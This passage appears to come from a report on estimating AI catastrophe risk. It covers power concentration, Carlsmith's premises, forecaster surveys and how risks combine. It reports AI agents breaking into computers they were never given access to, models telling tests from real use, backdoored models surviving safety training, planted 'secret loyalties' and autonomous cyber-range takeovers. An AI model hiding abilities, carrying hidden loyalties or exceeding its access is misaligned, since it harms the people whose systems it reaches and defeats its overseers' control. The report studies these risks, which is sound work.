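The companies compete, and their positions change. OpenAI was a much larger business than Anthropic at the start of 2025, but You and Bye report that Anthropic has since overtaken it. In Akimitsu's usage figures, every provider has less than a fifth of the market. Those figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They leave out people who use a company's own app, so the true shares could be quite different. Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. A company may have a large share because its products are good, and may lose that share if they get worse.

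Competition makes it harder for a single company to dominate a country, but it does little to stop a president who buys AI from five competing suppliers and uses it to replace his generals. In the slow pathway, competition drives the process, since companies replace workers because their rivals do. An assessor who finds the market competitive can therefore lower her estimate for a company takeover, but she should not apply the same reduction to the other pathways.

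Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the owners' position in another way. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that on some measures of performance a developer who vastly outspends its competitors gains only a temporary lead. Better hardware and algorithms gradually give developers on small budgets the same capability. (Someone who thinks that a single misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe would find this spread alarming, and measures that restrict it for safety's sake can increase concentration.)

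The risk from a temporary lead in AI depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly someone could use it to seize power. If cheaper models catch up after nine months and a seizure of power would take three years to prepare, the lead ends before anyone can use it. If AI cuts the preparation to three months, the cheaper models catch up too late. Someone who downloads a model would also need chips to run a million copies of it, and five companies own 71 per cent of those chips.

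The law is another obstacle to both pathways. Competition authorities can block mergers, courts can annul unlawful orders, and legislatures can forbid an army to put its weapons under one person's control. However, Akimitsu finds that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because they are abroad or under state control. Governments use export controls and subsidies to contest control of those parts. Laws also work only if people enforce them. A court order stops a coup only if officers obey the court rather than the plotters, and the seizure pathway begins with replacing those officers.

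Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the slow pathway on sociological grounds. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the danger worse but omits feedback that would slow it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. In his view, *Gradual Disempowerment* depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and changed how their societies used them.

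Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They doubt that people would necessarily notice the change and coordinate to stop it, because the pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, and they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. The disagreement is partly about whether people would react in time and partly about whether resistance still works once they are no longer needed. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies succeed because someone depends on the strikers, taxpayers or soldiers, so opposition has a much better chance if it starts while employers still need workers. Jedlička's argument therefore lowers the probability most if people react early. However, he expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict of its own, so the future would still not be safe.

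Past predictions of lasting monopoly have often failed. The US government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer industry. By the time it dropped the case in 1982, smaller and cheaper machines were transforming the market. In 2007 Victor Keegan asked in the Guardian whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly, and Facebook overtook it within about two years. Ben Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gives the older example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs.

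These cases are good evidence that an early lead in a new technology is often temporary. They are weaker evidence about AI, partly because it is easy to overlook the monopolies that lasted. Google has dominated web search for two decades, and in 2024 a US court found that it had kept its monopoly illegally. IBM's computers also could not have replaced a police force, as AI might. And when the aristocracy declined, its power went first to a new group of owners rather than to everyone else.

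### Evidence that would decide between the views

The two sides expect different things to happen, so an assessor can write down in advance what would change her estimate. Suppose she gives a 30 per cent probability to the view that the leading companies are becoming entrenched, and 70 per cent to the view that competition will keep wearing down their lead. She picks a test based on Epoch AI's illustration: whether two companies use at least 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power by mid-2028. She thinks this has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the first view is right and 20 per cent if the second is. If it happens, her probability for entrenchment becomes

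(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

If it doesn't happen, the same calculation gives 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18 per cent. The test is informative because the outcome is more likely under one view than the other. Another year of rapid revenue growth would be much less useful, since both sides expect it.

For open-weight models, the key measure is the delay between a company's first internal use of a capability and the release of a free model that matches it. A delay that shrinks, or stays short on tasks such as hacking and military planning, would support a lower estimate. A government could test its dependence on a supplier with a drill that runs a tax office on a second company's models for a week. If the drill goes smoothly, the first company has little leverage over the government.

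Researchers could also test directly whether auditors can detect secret loyalties. One team trains a hidden loyalty into some models but not others, and a second team tries to tell them apart. If the auditors find nearly all of the planted loyalties, even when the first team has tried hard to hide them, a coup through secret loyalties becomes less likely. If they do poorly, a clean audit would be little evidence that a real model has no secret loyalty.

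Assessing the slow pathway requires comparing countries over many years. The central claim of Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* would look doubtful if governments in the countries where labour's share of income falls furthest kept extending services and holding elections that they sometimes lose, and stronger if those governments began to ignore strikes and cut spending on education. When the paper appeared, labour's share in the United States had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so there was not yet a large fall to study. The evidence may also arrive late, because a population that discovers it has lost its influence may no longer have the means to regain it.

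## General-purpose and superintelligent systems: how their risk is estimated and missed

Assessors have no past cases of permanent loss of control to count, so they can either divide the pathway into steps and estimate each one, or ask forecasters how likely the whole outcome is. Published estimates range from about 0.1 per cent to 77 per cent. Some of that range comes from differences in the outcomes and dates used, and the rest from disagreement about how hard such systems will be to control and how well people would respond to early failures.

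### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The paper considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking; make and carry out plans; and understand what they would gain from power over people. Such a system may seek power, because power helps with most goals, and could work against people trying to contain it. This makes it a different kind of hazard from a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not react to the cleanup.

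The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 75% | 80% |
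| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
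| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith's result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every premise (capping the last at 100 per cent) multiplies the result by two and a half, even though ten points is a small change for judgements this uncertain. Subtracting ten from each gives 1.6 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

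Carlsmith also describes the product as a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if some of the premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a company might release one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk, so the total would be at most about 10 per cent on his original numbers. The estimate excludes cases where owners misuse an obedient system, so an assessor can add it to an estimate for power concentration without double-counting.

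The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people will build such systems and find them hard to make safe, but they were also more confident that society would contain the damage. Premise 6 is partly an ethical judgement about how bad a future run by AI systems would be. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate for that premise with Carlsmith's 95 per cent raises the product of their probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

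### Does a long chain push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls one way of misusing such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his description of three errors. When estimating a later stage, people don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look improbable.

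An invented example shows how much the failure to assume earlier stages can matter. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that AI is hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three things goes wrong with a probability of 90 per cent, and if it is easy, with a probability of 10 per cent. Taken separately, each failure has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. The correct probability of all three is

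0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The product of these probabilities is too low because each failure is evidence that AI is hard to control. After one failure, the probability of the next should rise from 50 to 82 per cent, and after two, to 89 per cent. An assessor who doesn't fully assume that the earlier failures have happened will keep her later estimates too close to 50 per cent.

Choosing middling probabilities out of caution can also make the combined estimate too low. Someone who believes that each of six steps is 95 per cent likely should put the chance of all six at 74 per cent. If she writes 85 per cent for each step to be modest, she gets 38 per cent.

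The superforecasters' answers are some evidence that this happens in practice. They put the probability that all six premises are true at 1 per cent, five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the product of a group's medians does not generally equal the median of its members' products.

Carlsmith replies that when an argument has very few premises, it is easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong. A reader who considers "AI takes over" as a single step may not notice that it requires developers to miss the problem, governments to ignore the early damage, and every later attempt at correction to fail. Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate in stages how many visitors will become customers, and do much better than with a single guess. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft says that in geopolitics, people tend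 to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and that going through the steps corrects this.

A long list can also raise an estimate, if its items are separate chances for disaster rather than steps that must all occur for disaster to happen. In his reply to a sceptical blogger, the MIRI researcher Max Harms imagines that humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and that someone who knows nothing in particular about any of those years gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one. Harms calculates that the probability of disaster is then 63 per cent.

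The blogger, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, had used five stages:

1. People build superintelligent agents (90 per cent).
2. Ordinary training fails to make them safe (30 per cent).
3. Better methods fail too (30 per cent).
4. Nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40 per cent).
5. The systems are able to overpower humanity (80 per cent).

The blogger multiplies his estimates for each stage and gets 2.6 per cent. He rejects the charge of fallacy because his estimate for each stage assumes the earlier failures. Harms replies that stating this assumption does not guarantee he applied it correctly, and that the list of stages omits other routes, such as a single rogue system among many safe ones or a gradual loss of influence. The blogger puts the risk from misuse of AI separately at 8 per cent, about three times his figure for misalignment, so quoting only the 2.6 per cent as his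 estimate of AI risk leaves out most of it.

The number of steps does not explain the largest disagreements. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which comes to 77 per cent. The largest part of the gap comes from the last premise, that systems in use go on to disempower humanity, where Soares's figure is almost five times Carlsmith's.

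Soares and Carlsmith disagree about that premise partly because they disagree about whether there would be useful warnings. Soares expects abilities to arrive suddenly, because a design for a molecular machine that is 90 per cent right does not have 90 per cent of the effect. Carlsmith answers that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved over the years. If dangerous AI develops like aeroplanes, people will see smaller failures first and have time to act. An assessor learns more from deciding how far she agrees with each of them than from adding or removing steps in the estimate. She can still check her arithmetic by estimating the conclusion directly and looking for the cause of any large difference between the two results.

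### What forecasters expect

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median probabilities by 2100, from all causes combined, were 20 per cent for catastrophe and 6 per cent for extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 per cent for catastrophe and 1 per cent for extinction.

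The table sets the tournament's forecasts for AI beside those of later surveys and panels.

| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, concerned experts | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
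| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 10% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | About 10% |

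These rows do not all measure the same thing. The question for AI researchers includes a world in which everyone lives comfortably under the control of machines, but the expert panel's endpoint excludes it. A figure with no date should also be at least as high as the same person's figure for 2100.

Even on identical questions, AI experts in the tournament put the probability of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The experts know more about the technology, but they may have chosen to work on it because it worried them. The superforecasters have better forecasting records, but mostly on short-term questions.

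The tournament's early results do not settle whether to trust superforecasters or experts on existential risk. By the time of *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given the progress AI made on four benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts had given it 24.6 per cent. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters had no consistent view on existential risk.

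An assessor who trusts both groups equally could average 3 and 0.38 per cent to get 1.7 per cent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which gives 1.1 per cent. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that either group might simply be right. The assessor should report the two original figures beside either average, because few people in the tournament may have believed a number in between.

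Discussion has done little to close the gap. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes how 22 people with opposing views looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither side moved much. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. Much of their dispute is about timing, since they agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, at 30 per cent, and the concerned participants put it at 40 per cent.

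The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its newer panel's answers from May and June 2026. The experts' estimates depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. They gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1 per cent chance if progress to 2030 is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 per cent, a twelvefold difference. The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put this at 70 per cent and experts at 62, so the superforecasters' low estimates for extinction do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

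Surveys of AI researchers have larger samples but do not select people for skill in forecasting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear an apocalypse. If others declined for the same reason, the median risk estimate is too high. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey that four versions of the risk question produced similar answers, with medians of 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the other. This addresses the wording of one question, but not whether the people who answered the survey differ from those who declined.

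*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 models from 33 developers with those of 1,321 researchers who were asked the same question. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. These answers are weak evidence about the risk itself because the models learned from human writing, including these surveys. An assessor who counts the models as another group of experts may be counting the same opinions twice.

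### Estimates that go out of date

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how well they can attack simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 a model beat its small, weakly defended range for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened company network in every completed run. They did so without human help, although the network's designers had left no deliberate way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

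In May, the evidence supported the claim that AI could not break into such a network alone, but the claim proved wrong before the end of the year. Suppose an assessor had given the break-in step a 2 per cent chance, in a pathway with a total probability of 0.1 per cent. If she now raises that step to 80 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, the total becomes 4 per cent. She might not go as high as 100 per cent because the test had no active defenders, the models ran without their safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

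Slower trends also make old tests misleading. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If that length triples every year, a nine-month-old test understates it by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3. An assessor should therefore record which model each estimate refers to and when she will revise it. For abilities that improve quickly, such as hacking, yearly revision would have been too slow in 2026.

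In Carlsmith's argument, new capabilities most directly affect premise 1, which concerns capability. Raising its probability from 65 to 100 per cent increases the product of all the premises only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. But rapid progress also leaves researchers less time to make systems safe and governments less time to respond, so premises 3, 4 and 5 should probably rise too. An assessor who updates only premise 1 will raise the overall estimate too little.

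### Evidence that arrives late

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. The public often learned of these break-ins months later. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents by mid-October, most from May or June. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

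A delay like this changes what silence means. Suppose that in early summer an assessor thought it equally likely that such break-ins were common or rare. If they were common, there was a 90 per cent chance that at least one had happened by then, and if they were rare, 10 per cent. With immediate disclosure, a lack of reports would lower her probability for "common" from 50 to 10 per cent. Now suppose companies take months to report. She might then have an 80 per cent chance of seeing no reports if break-ins were common and 98 per cent if they were rare. The same silence lowers her probability only to

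0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 45%

Late disclosure also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope. He gave premise 4 a 35 per cent chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to alert people before a very large one occurred. A warning that reaches governments after three months can do less good, and by then the company may be using a more capable model.

Assessors may never see some evidence of risk. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after release, until seizing power was worth the risk. Safe and unsafe systems would then both be likely to behave well, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in October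 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The incidents are also easy to over-interpret. Their known damage is far below premise 4's threshold of $1 trillion. In some cases the agents had been told in their instructions that everything around them was simulated, and they discounted signs that it was real. That is clearer evidence of recklessness in pursuit of a task than of a drive for power. It still raises the probability that a more capable system would ignore limits its makers thought they had set.

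### The case that the risk is overestimated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. Hospitals, banks and armies have even stronger reasons to be cautious with AI, since their mistakes can do serious harm. On this view, a long time passes between a model showing an ability in the laboratory and anyone letting it use that ability, and people can use that time to find faults.

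Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human power comes largely from technology, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. Those people can audit systems, limit their access, monitor them and shut them down. Nobody would put a system in charge of anything important if it would turn the world into paperclips when told to make paperclips. It would first have to prove itself in less important work, where such a literal reading of instructions would soon show.

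This is a strong argument against estimates that treat a model's intelligence as enough for it to take over the world. It gives reasons to lower the probabilities of premises 4 and 5, which the superforecasters also rated far lower than Carlsmith did. Halving the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 in response would divide Carlsmith's result by eight, giving 0.6 per cent.

Slow adoption limits the power that people give to an AI system, but in the 2026 incidents the agents reached computers that nobody had given them access to, and some did so during tests, before any customer had adopted them. The argument that AI must first prove itself also assumes that success in minor work predicts behaviour in major work, an assumption that fails if a model can tell when people are testing it. Caution may also be a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that if safe methods are more expensive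 or reduce performance, developers who use them fall behind those who don't, and so do people who rely on safe systems to defend themselves.

Other critics question whether advanced AI would seek power at all. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines systems that usefully run a shop or direct traffic without pursuing their goal by every available means. Businesses might prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also doubts that small errors in a system's values would be disastrous. AI that learns to draw faces from photographs rarely leaves out the nose, and AI that learns human values from examples might be similarly accurate. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results that others have used to argue that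 agents with many different goals would seek power.

Harms, replying to the blogger, is less hopeful about the values AI would learn from people. He argues that a system trained on human approval may learn to tell people what they want to hear, and that slaveholders who trained an AI this way would get one that defended slavery. He thinks today's models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. Grace's point about businesses is harder to answer, because it concerns which systems people will choose to build. The spread of agents that work for long periods without supervision is some evidence against her point, but an agent can complete a long task without pursuing any goal beyond it.

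Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that people can check soon. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI model that matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July 2026 is close to the limit Narayanan and Kapoor set for forecasting. An assessor should give less weight to the claim that people with ordinary tools can keep up if later models clearly beat good human teams, and more weight if models stay level with those teams for several years while their other abilities improve.

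## Calculating the total when sources may not be independent

Suppose that three teams each estimate the probability that a different source of AI risk will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as a million deaths by the end of 2050. Their estimates, invented for this example, are 10 per cent for applications, 15 per cent for owners' power and 20 per cent for general-purpose systems. An assessor wants to use them to calculate the total risk, which is the probability that at least one of the three sources causes such a catastrophe.

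If each team had counted only the futures in which its own source caused the first catastrophe of the period, she could add the figures and get 45 per cent. But teams that work separately usually consider only their own source. For example, a dictator who rules through AI might starve a million people in 2035, and an AI system might escape control and do as much harm in 2045. Two teams would count that future, so the sum would include it twice.

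### The limits on the total

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. Owners' power causes a catastrophe in 150 of them, general-purpose systems cause one in 200, and both do so in 40. Adding 150 and 200 counts these 40 futures twice, so the number with at least one catastrophe is 150 + 200 − 40 = 310, which is 31 per cent. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is the overlap, which neither team has estimated. If it is zero, the total is 35 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, the total is 20 per cent. It can't be larger than that, because owners' power causes a catastrophe in only 150 futures. Two events must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. For example, events with probabilities of 60 and 70 per cent coincide in at least 30 per cent of futures.

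The same reasoning gives limits for any number of sources:

largest of p₁, p₂, … pₙ ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The total can't be lower than the largest probability, because it includes every future in which that source causes a catastrophe. It can't be higher than the sum, because the sum counts each of the relevant futures at least once. (If the sum is more than 100 per cent, the upper limit is 100 per cent.)

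The total for the three sources is between 20 and 45 per cent. It is 20 per cent if applications and owners' power cause catastrophes only in futures where general-purpose systems also cause one, and 45 per cent if no future contains catastrophes from more than one source.

These limits hold however the sources affect one another. With three sources, the upper limit is at most three times the lower, because the sum of three numbers is at most three times the largest. Published estimates for general-purpose systems alone vary far more, from about 0.1 to 77 per cent. An assessor with only three sources and little time should therefore spend most of that time estimating the risk from each source.

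### The total for independent sources

If the sources are independent, so that learning what some of them have caused doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the easiest route is to calculate the chance that nothing happens. Applications cause no catastrophe with a probability of 90 per cent, owners' power with 85 and general-purpose systems with 80, so the chance of no catastrophe at all is

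0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612

and the total risk is 1 − 0.612, or 38.8 per cent. In general,

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The result is much closer to the upper limit than to the lower one, and for small probabilities it is almost the same as the sum. If the three figures were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 per cent, the formula would give 0.449 per cent and simple addition 0.45. Adding small risks therefore introduces little error if they are independent. If they are strongly dependent, the total could be as low as 0.20 per cent, less than half the sum.

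### A common cause

There are good reasons to doubt that AI risks are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competition may weaken safeguards, organisational failures may give AI systems wider access, and misuse may involve systems that act on their own. They write the combined risk as an unspecified function of the separate pathways and give no number for it, because that would require explicitly accounting for how the pathways overlap and depend on each other. An assessor who needs a number can start by including a single condition that the pathways share in the calculation.

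Suppose that all three risks exist only if advanced AI arrives before 2050, and that this has a probability of 50 per cent. If it arrives, applications cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20 per cent, owners' power with 30 and general-purpose systems with 40, independently of one another. The overall probabilities are half of these, so they are still 10, 15 and 20 per cent, and no team would have to change its estimate. The total does change:

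0.50 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.50 × 0.664 = 33.2%

Half of the futures now contain no catastrophe. The same amount of risk falls in the other half, where catastrophes coincide more often, so fewer futures contain at least one. The chance that all three sources cause a catastrophe rises from 0.3 per cent to 1.2 per cent (0.50 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40).

| Sources that cause a catastrophe | Never together | Independent | Common cause | Greatest possible overlap |
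|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 61.2% | 66.8% | 80% |
| Exactly one | 45% | 32.9% | 22.6% | 5% |
| Exactly two | 0% | 5.6% | 9.4% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 10% |
| **At least one** | **45%** | **38.8%** | **33.2%** | **20%** |

The average number of sources that cause a catastrophe is 0.45 in every column. If the harm from two catastrophes is the sum of their separate harms, expected harm is also the same in every column, and a government that wants to minimise it can ignore dependence. Dependence matters if the government wants to know its chance of reaching 2050 without a catastrophe. It also matters if emergency services could cope with one catastrophe but not two, because the common cause raises the chance of two or more from 5.9 to 10.6 per cent.

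A common cause lowers the total more when it is less likely. If advanced AI had only a 25 per cent chance of arriving, the same three estimates would require conditional risks of 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and the total would fall to 23.8 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, the total would fall to its lower limit of 20 per cent, because general-purpose systems would be certain to cause a catastrophe if advanced AI arrived.

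Today's software already does damage, so it is unrealistic to assume that applications are harmless without advanced AI. Suppose applications have a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if advanced AI arrives and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't, which still averages 10 per cent. The total is then just under 35 per cent, between the results for the full common cause and for independence.

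Dependence can also raise the total, when a shared condition pushes two risks in opposite directions. Fierce competition between AI companies might make it more likely that one of them releases a system it can't control, but less likely that any one owner comes to dominate. Suppose that fierce and weak competition are equally likely. With fierce competition, the risk is 30 per cent from general-purpose systems and 5 per cent from owners' power. With weak competition, the risks are 10 and 25 per cent. The averages are again 20 and 15 per cent, but the total for these two sources is 33 per cent, slightly above the 32 per cent that independence would give.

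If the three teams reported the conditional figures of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, someone who mistook them for overall probabilities would get a total of 66.4 per cent, twice the correct total.

### Why dependence matters more in a long list

In the survey of 272 experts, 18 risks each had at least a 10 per cent probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the highest figure was 21.5 per cent. The lower limit for the total is therefore 21.5 per cent. The sum is at least 17 × 10 + 21.5 = 191.5 per cent, so the upper limit is 100 per cent. If the 18 risks were independent, then even at 10 per cent each the total would be

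1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Using the published figures for the five most severe risks raises this to about 91 per cent.

The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did not estimate either figure. To see how much a shared cause could matter, suppose the 18 risks exist only under one condition, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which has a probability of 25 per cent. Suppose also that each risk then has at least a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. At least one catastrophe would be almost certain under that condition and impossible otherwise, so the total would be about 25 per cent, although the same survey answers are also compatible with a total of 91 per cent.

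The choice between assuming independence and assuming a common cause changed the total by less than six percentage points with three sources, but it can change the total by more than 60 with 18, so anyone who combines a long list should state what they assumed about dependence. The range from 21.5 to 100 per cent requires no such assumption. It also remains valid if two entries partly describe the same event, as dangerous capabilities and weapons do in this survey, because its limits allow for any amount of overlap. However, a government learns little more from a range that wide than from the highest single estimate.

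### Safeguards that fail together

Any one source is enough to cause a catastrophe, but a single working safeguard may prevent it. Dependence between safeguards therefore raises the total risk, unlike dependence between sources, which lowers it, because dependent safeguards are more likely to all fail at once.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each of which fails with a probability of 0.1. Harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten techniques fail together, so the probability of harm is 0.1 and using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

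Engineers have studied the cases in between for decades. A common cause failure, as Čepin, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines it, occurs when two or more components are in a failed state at the same time as a direct result of a shared root cause. The beta factor method is a simple way to estimate the effect. The engineer assumes that a certain share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components together, while the rest are independent. For Dung and Mai's ten techniques, the results would be roughly these:

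| Share of each technique's failures due to a shared cause | Probability that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 |

Even a 1 per cent share makes joint failure ten million times as likely as it would be if the techniques were independent. Adding more techniques also soon makes little difference. With a 10 per cent share, the probability that all three of three techniques fail is about 1.07 per cent, and adding seven more reduces it only to 1.00 per cent.

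Nobody has measured this share for AI safety techniques. Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven general conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques have many of these conditions in common, though with notable variation. One condition is unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the loss of performance or other drawback that a safe system may involve. A company that falls behind its rivals might drop several techniques that carry a high safety tax at once. A sudden jump in capabilities could also defeat several techniques that had worked on weaker models. The analysis is theoretical, but they also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a "backdoor" in a model, so that it misbehaved only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, even in combination, could fail to remove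 the backdoor.

Whether safeguards fail together affects which ones are worth funding. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If the company adds one that fails only 5 per cent of the time, but always when the first has failed too, both will fail together 5 per cent of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, both will fail together only 2 per cent of the time, so this is the better choice even though the added safeguard is less reliable on its own. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often give priority to techniques that fail independently of existing ones, and that they keep some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

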